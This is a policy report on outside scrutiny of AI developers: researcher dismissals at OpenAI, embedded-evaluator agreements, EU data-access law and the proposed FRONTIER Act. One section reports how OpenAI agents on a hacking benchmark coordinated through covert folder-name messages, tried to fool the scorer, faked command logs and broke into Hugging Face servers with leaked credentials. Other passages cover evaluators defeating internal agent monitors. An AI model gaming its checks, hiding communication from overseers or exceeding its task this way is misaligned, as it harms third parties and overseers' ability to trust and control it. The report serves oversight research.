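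In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking the story or dealing with outsiders in ways their jobs did not allow. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during the investigation, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he believed the real reason for his firing was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

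Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once had permission to use the inbox, had asked the company to remove her access, and reported her mistake within minutes of clicking on a sensitive message. OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it did object to.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and it may have evidence it cannot publish. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company has not said whether it told the researchers what the further breach of trust was.

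Whichever side is right, the dismissals could discourage other staff from contacting outsiders, because employees may not know which contacts are safe. In a post quoted by CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outside groups. Korbak told the Journal much the same. This evidence comes from two people in dispute with the company, and nobody has surveyed the remaining staff. OpenAI says that its staff debate safety every day and that many of its researchers still work with outside organisations.

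Even a modest chilling effect could make it much less likely that anyone reports a problem. Suppose that 20 employees know about a problem and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 1%, the figure falls to about 18%. If only three people know, it falls from about 14% to 3%. Companies tend to limit knowledge of their most sensitive projects to small groups, so outsiders are least likely to hear from insiders about those projects.

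OpenAI had earlier disputes of this kind. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes two dismissals in 2024. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed plans to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, but Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* reports that she denied it. An employee's criticism of a company does not prove that the company dismissed them for it, but a repeated pattern gives investigators reason to look for documents.

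In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, although the researchers had feared it would abandon outside evaluation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they gave less access than Altman had promised in September.

### Subpoenas and visa bans

Companies and governments can pressure outside groups as well as employees. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home with a demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He regarded it as intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported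 Musk in the case and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics.

A party to a lawsuit may legitimately ask whether its opponent is behind a supposedly independent campaign. But a small nonprofit must spend money and time answering such a demand, even if a court later narrows it. Employees considering contacting the group may also fear that the company will obtain their messages.

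In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country. They included Imran Ahmed and the two leaders of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Ahmed heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which has tested chatbots as well as social media. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of leading efforts to coerce American platforms into censoring Americans' views. HateAid called the ban an act of repression. Ahmed already lived in the United States, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

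The claim about allies depends on officials wanting help from outside monitors. The visa bans show that a government may see them as opponents, particularly when they help a foreign regulator enforce its rules against companies from that government's country.

### Errors, leaks and selective attention

Outsiders may have no way to check a report that relies on confidential sources. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's story about the new model "confused", but readers without access to the model's design could not tell which details were wrong. Pachocki also said, however, that he was worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor.

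A disputed report can also gain authority as others repeat it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* discusses a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI disputed the report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor whose entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that states the dissolution as fact. The monitor carries a disclaimer that its contents are not the OECD's official views, but an official searching for incidents could easily miss the dispute.

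Leaks are an unreliable way to monitor a company because they depend on someone willing to take a risk. They can also make cooperation harder. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that The Information's story had undermined their efforts to persuade companies to agree on limits for models that nobody could monitor. When Anthropic offered METR staff "employee-like access" that autumn, it excluded model designs because it considered them especially likely to leak.

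Journalists also have to choose stories that people will read. A chatbot that flirts with children makes a stronger headline than a small but consistent error in a program that screens job applicants, although the error may affect more people. Companies may be similarly selective in their responses. Meta quickly told Reuters that it had removed the passages about children but was slower to respond about those on race.

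Heavy coverage does not necessarily lead to new rules. In a dataset of worldwide news coverage, Google searches and regulatory events from 2015 to 2025, AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 to 1.00 a month after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. News coverage of AI was at its most positive then, so alarming stories probably do not fully explain the rise. The amount of coverage did not help predict regulation once the analysis controlled for how often people searched for AI. The tests could not establish whether public interest led to regulation or both simply rose together. The analysis also counted all AI news, including product launches, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a single investigation that gives an official a named company and a document to request.

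## Access that AI developers grant to outside evaluators

AI developers voluntarily give some outsiders access to test unreleased models or check how the company manages its risks. These evaluators can see material that journalists get only through leaks and lawsuits. However, the developer chooses them, decides what they may examine and, to varying degrees, controls what they may publish. Until 2026, most evaluators tested models over the internet shortly before release. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies.

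### What each level of access can test

| Access | What the evaluator sees | Claims it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product, with its safeguards | How often users get wrong, biased or dangerous answers |
| Interface with safeguards off | The same model without its filters or trained refusals | Whether the model could help with an attack if its safeguards failed |
| Weights and internals | The numbers set in training and the computations behind each answer | Whether the model conceals something that its answers don't reveal |
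| Training data and records | Training runs, earlier versions, test results and logs of internal use | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and whether the model misbehaved inside the company |
| Staff and internal messages | Interviews, meetings and workplace chat | Whether the company follows its own safety rules and acts on warnings |

If a public chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, the model may lack the skill, or a filter may have blocked the answer. An evaluator needs the filter switched off to tell which. Developers have provided some access of this kind for years. OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of hacking, laboratory planning and deception, among other things.

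Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that evaluators need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. With the weights, a tester can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, or retrain it slightly to bring out abilities it normally suppresses. Documents, code and training data can then help explain why the model failed.

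Some experiments support giving evaluators more than query access. In one that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result does not show which of them mattered.

Goyal and colleagues' own test of lie detection gives a clearer comparison. They scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Detectors without access to a model's internal layers averaged 0.90 after training on 3,000 conversations. Those that used a single internal layer averaged 0.92 after only 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. But detectors with full access and the most training data averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from their training data. White-box access can therefore greatly reduce the data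 an evaluator needs, but it does not yet provide a general lie detector.

Deep access doesn't guarantee a reliable audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues use four "AI Assurance Levels" to grade audits by how much confidence they justify. The levels range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An evaluator who sees only files the developer chose cannot reach the top level, however sensitive those files are.

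### Why evaluators want to work on site

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model may do its worst damage while the company uses it internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And models increasingly show evaluation awareness, meaning they can tell that someone is testing them and may behave differently. Apollo was already trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion.

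*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case in more detail. It defines embedded evaluators as having access comparable to that of employees who assess similar risks. Working on site lets them ask the person responsible about a surprising result. It can also be more secure, because the developer doesn't have to send sensitive material elsewhere. American banks and meat producers, like nuclear plants, already have inspectors on site.

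Early trials suggest that this kind of access helps evaluators find flaws. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In October, METR reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, who also found new weaknesses. These flaws were in the companies' internal monitoring, so nobody could have found them by questioning a public chatbot.

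Developers also have real reasons to worry about granting access. An evaluator on site will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and may find misconduct that exposes the company to lawsuits. Hackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and making them wait before they join a competitor.

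### The breach of Hugging Face

The largest test of outside access so far followed an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular vulnerability and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks.

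METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Some agents with impossible tasks searched the store for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents. On the evening of July 8, one of them began leaving messages there by creating folders with the text in their names. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

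The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task. However, they had read the test's published description and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI had not included it, so the flags would probably have passed anyway.

The agents turned to Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, for clues about the scorer. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets that made the company's servers return unrelated data, and by the afternoon they were running their own code on those servers. About 700 agents took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but reasoned that it would help the group.

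Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### What three investigators could establish

OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research visited OpenAI's offices for two days starting July 29. OpenAI gave them about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in this material, and OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits, starting August 5 and August 15. They didn't receive a nearly complete set, about 1,300 records in total, until the last visit. They also spoke at length to nine OpenAI researchers.

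Three people could not read this much material. METR says the records were often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the average was only two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, the whole set would contain about 2 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to finish it.

The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents, using around $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code was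 malicious. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but said it might not have detected a lie.

The investigators could at least check whether OpenAI had given them the right records. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. An outsider who accepted OpenAI's first selection without checking it could not have known how much was missing.

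The investigation also changed the public account of the incident. The Decoder had reported that the agents were trying to steal test answers, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR also found faked records of commands in about 7% of the agents' histories. All the fakes it found were small experiments, and in the cases it saw, agents that discussed altering their records aimed to deceive the scorer, not people.

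The agreed terms prevented the investigators from answering some questions a regulator would probably ask. The seven agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour and the test. They excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the company had responded, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also could not query the unreleased research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and barred its own researchers from it too.

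OpenAI also used its right to redact the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. OpenAI removed some details of how the research model had been trained and used. METR stated that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR also acknowledged that its staff knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides little evidence of whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

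### The September pledges and the White House Accord

The breach increased pressure on developers to accept closer scrutiny. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Reuters reports that he said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

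Later that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The document has no rules on how evaluators should work, so a company can satisfy it with far less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

In a public letter, evaluators asked for minimum conditions: control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

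The companies' first negotiating positions fell well short of their pledges. Two unnamed people told Reuters that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic's position had begun to change by October 8.

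### The two embedded schemes

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. California sued OpenAI in the same period over the loss of control of its models.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
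|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | A separate task for each assessor, on model alignment and safeguards |
| Team and duration | Six people, under a pledge of continuing evaluation | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and documents |
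| Staff interviews | Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as speaking directly to employees | Mainly staff whom OpenAI has approved; assessors can ask for others |
| Internal messages | Not among the exclusions that Reuters lists | No access to Slack, the company's chat system, according to a critic |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined, and METR can dispute it publicly | Confidential information, though Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |
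| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings | Apollo plans two reports; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. METR is in the top tier, which has the most favourable terms. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier see less, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons. Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control therefore does not yet cover every evaluator at his company.

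OpenAI's agreements differ from one another more than the table can show. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

- Does training reward subversion?
- Can tests bring it out?
- Does it happen during internal use?
- Would signs of it be detectable in the model's reasoning?

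METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run yet of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can set its own priorities within that run, and has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests to see how well they capture deception and other faults.

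Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models while OpenAI trains them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models, but Goodfire also plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Under the California report's definitions, Goodfire would be closer to a second-party assessor than a third-party one.

Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from an OpenAI employee only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Requiring confirmation protects OpenAI against mistaken gossip, but it also means that an employee's account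 of a hidden problem may never be published.

### What critics say is missing

Many researchers said that OpenAI's scheme fell short of Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could use Slack. She said interviews matter because employees point out what evaluators have missed.

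If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Staff who had just seen OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers might therefore hesitate to raise a concern. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

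OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that the assessors had "deep access" to the sensitive tools and models that mattered most for the safety claims they were checking. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which said that the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

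These replies answer some of the objections. A team with a narrow question may need only some of the company's records, and four specialist teams together may find more than a single general team would. But an evaluator that cannot read internal messages or speak freely to staff will struggle to discover problems outside its assigned question. The scheme probably meets the Accord's loose terms, but it does not provide employee-like access, as Apollo's description of it as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation suggests.

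Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the access Anthropic granted but said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not audit a frontier developer. He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and said a small group would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Others in the same article were more enthusiastic. The Hugging Face investigation supports Krell's point about volume, since three people had to use unreliable AI analysis to examine a few days of activity.

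Charnock and colleagues propose a stricter standard than either company has adopted in full. Evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. They would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body. In time, the most serious would go to a government agency if the company had not dealt with them. Without that last step, regulators might not learn of a grave problem an evaluator had found until the public report appeared.

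### A redacted study of Anthropic's pace

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is developing its models shows how much the public can learn from a redacted report. The study was separate from the embedded scheme and began before it. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August 2026, METR analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It then gave Anthropic a report of around 100 pages and published a redacted version on November 5.

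According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research explained much of the change, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would take effect in the next 12 months, though it said it might have missed some. It also warned that the acceleration might not extend beyond well-specified tasks.

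Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

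McCandlish's argument about risk is plausible because a detailed explanation of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to every competitor. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had strong commercial reasons for secrecy. Readers cannot tell from the redacted report how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to publish.

The public still learned something Anthropic had not told it. METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, which only someone with inside access could have done, and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. An official reading the redacted study would know which documents to ask for, but could not check METR's estimate or its explanation of the cause. The full report would be far more useful to a regulator with the power to demand it.

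### Who pays the evaluators

METR does not accept payment from the companies for these assessments and relies on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the organisation does accept free access and tokens from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The $400,000 of credits for the Hugging Face investigation was one such contribution.

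METR refuses fees and has been willing to criticise a developer's claims. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the company's February 2026 report and draws on non-public material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Anthropic continued to work with METR afterwards. But even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer to invite it back, as METR's remarks about the Hugging Face report show. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

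Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Its partnership with Accenture will test that rule. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would evaluate Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. This need not bias Faculty's findings, but Accenture has more to lose from a dispute with a leading developer than a charity that takes no fees would.

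An evaluator that hopes to be acquired later also has a reason to please the likely buyer, even if it owns none of the buyer's shares. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Repeat business can create a similar incentive without anyone asking for a favourable report. Suppose a developer rehires an evaluator 90% of the time after a favourable report, but only 50% of the time after a critical one. An evaluator that is rehired and always reports favourably can expect 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 more fees. A critical report lowers its chance of being rehired by 40 percentage points, so it costs the evaluator 0.4 × 10 = 4 fees on average. A rule tying an evaluator to one developer at a time, which the companies discussed in October, would make it harder to replace the lost income elsewhere.

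Anthropic acknowledged in September that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. One option is a pooled fund that all the developers would pay into. A body that none of them controlled would choose each evaluator and set the fee. The Gujarat pollution experiment used a similar arrangement, in which a central fund paid randomly assigned auditors. Evaluators would then not lose future fees by writing a critical report. However, the developer would still control access, and could limit an evaluator it disliked to two days on site and a small selection of files.

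## Legal rights to access and legal protection for testing

A developer that voluntarily gives an evaluator access can also narrow the terms or refuse the next request. The law can reduce evaluators' dependence on developers' consent by giving outsiders a right to data, requiring developers to undergo assessment, or protecting people who test a system without permission. A right to data suits a university researcher with a planned study, while compulsory assessment mainly creates work for professional auditors. Someone who tests a public chatbot uninvited mostly needs protection from bans and lawsuits.

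### A researcher's route to platform data in Europe

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, contains the most developed right to data. It covers platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes to access.

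The simpler route is for public data, such as posts anyone can read. The researcher applies directly to the company, which might provide an API or a searchable library. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and need it to study a risk to society. They don't have to work at a university, so a nonprofit watchdog can apply.

The other route leads to a company's internal data and is only for "vetted" researchers. It has five steps:

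1. The researcher designs a study of a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, or of the company's measures against one.
2. The researcher applies through an online portal to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. For many large American platforms, that country is Ireland.
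3. The researcher shows that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the result, can protect the data and need what they are asking for. They must also disclose their funding and promise to publish the results free of charge.
4. If the coordinator is satisfied, it sends the company a formal request for the data.
5. The company has 15 days to ask for a change. It may do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because access would seriously weaken security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

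The platform can object to a request, but a public official decides who gets the data. An objection based on trade secrets could still remove the most revealing material, especially if a coordinator lacks the expertise to challenge it.

The Digital Services Act entered into force in November 2022, but vetted researchers' right to request data depended on rules that the Commission adopted only in July 2025. According to Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025), those rules took effect on October 29, 2025, and cover data on how platforms' recommendation systems and algorithms work. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) found that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hindered research at the end of that year.

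The entry conditions also exclude many of the outsiders who find problems. The Polish regulator UKE's notice *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data* lists, among the criteria, belonging to an independent scientific institution and having no commercial ties. A reporter at a commercial newspaper would struggle to meet either. A watchdog group that mainly campaigns would probably have to use the public-data route or work with a university.

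Van de Kerkhof (2025) explains in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* that regulators have a separate right to demand data for their own investigations. An official who reads a worrying study can therefore ask the platform for the underlying records and check the outside researcher's work.

### Enforcement against X, and the position of chatbots

In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. One concerned researchers' access to public data. The Commission found that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting the data themselves, including by automated means, and that its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The fine also covered the other two breaches, which concerned misleading account verification and an inadequate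 archive of advertisements.

Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also making it too hard for researchers to get public data. All three cases concerned the simpler route. They show that the Commission will enforce a right to public posts, but they give little indication of how it would handle a dispute over a company's internal test results.

Most AI products were not designed as social networks or search engines, so they do not fit easily into this law. ChatGPT comes closest because it can search the web. OpenAI reported that this feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. But the duty to share data applies only after the Commission designates a service. A designation limited to search could also exclude conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web, including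 many in which it might encourage a delusion.

Researchers can more easily seek data about a chatbot if it is built into a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's use of Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's AI company, treating the chatbot as part of the platform's risks. A researcher could use the same reasoning to request data on how Grok affects users of X, or on Meta's chatbots inside Facebook and Instagram.

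Even then, the researcher would get data about a risk on the platform but no general right to examine the model's weights or test an unreleased version. The EU's AI Act regulates the models but has no equivalent of Article 40 for independent researchers.

### External evaluation under the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

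Under that chapter, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions. The developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

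The developer chooses the evaluators. Their available reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, subject to existing confidentiality agreements. Developers need to publish only a summary of their risk reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code does more for outside evaluators once a model is on the market. Developers must give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable models, the models' written reasoning and, where available, versions with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. An academic laboratory could apply without an invitation, but it could not appeal to an independent official if the developer turned it down.

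### Assessment laws in the American states

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors but would not have required any audits. As first drafted, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. It applied to audits that other state laws required and added no new requirement. Neither bill became law that year. Both might have helped officials tell competent auditors from poor ones, but they would not have given researchers or journalists access to a model.

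Illinois has since passed a frontier safety law, SB 315. The sponsors of a bill in Congress drafted it partly to replace SB 315 and the frontier safety laws of California and New York with a national law.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would create two kinds of compulsory assessment.

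The wider duty is an annual audit of whether a company complies with its own published safety framework. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if they had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the records, system access and staff interviews it reasonably needs, but may require the auditor to read documents on site and may restrict note-taking.

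A company could pass this audit by following a weak framework. The bill therefore adds a more demanding assessment for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. These companies would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, using the bill's test that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would cover internal use as well as released products.

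The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not soften the text first. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it would do about any recommendations, and the verifier would have another 7 days to judge whether that was enough. By day 30, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

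These terms would fix several weaknesses of voluntary evaluation. A verifier could demand unredacted records, and officials could see the verifier's full report. Commerce could also revoke the licence of a verifier that approved a dangerous model without identifying the fault, which would give verifiers a reason to be strict. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and could hire a more lenient one next time. The bill doesn't require random assignment of verifiers or a central fund to pay them, both of which the Gujarat experiment used for its auditors.

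Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the bill because it would create a market for such verifiers. Freedman heads Fathom, which promotes this model of regulation. Specialist testers could benefit even without a licence, because a verifier may subcontract parts of an assessment to them.

Other outsiders, such as journalists and academics, would gain less. They could read the redacted reports, which must explain the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them. Federal or state officials could ask for a review if a redaction in a verifier's report looked too broad, but a newspaper could not. The bill also exempts verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests. Members of the public could report a critical safety incident to the government in confidence. Officials would have to review every incident report from a developer,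 but could choose whether to review one from the public.

The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* of the whole bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no right to data for independent researchers and no protection for people who test models uninvited.

### Where the federal bills stand

As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act had not become law. It had gone to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a vote in December.

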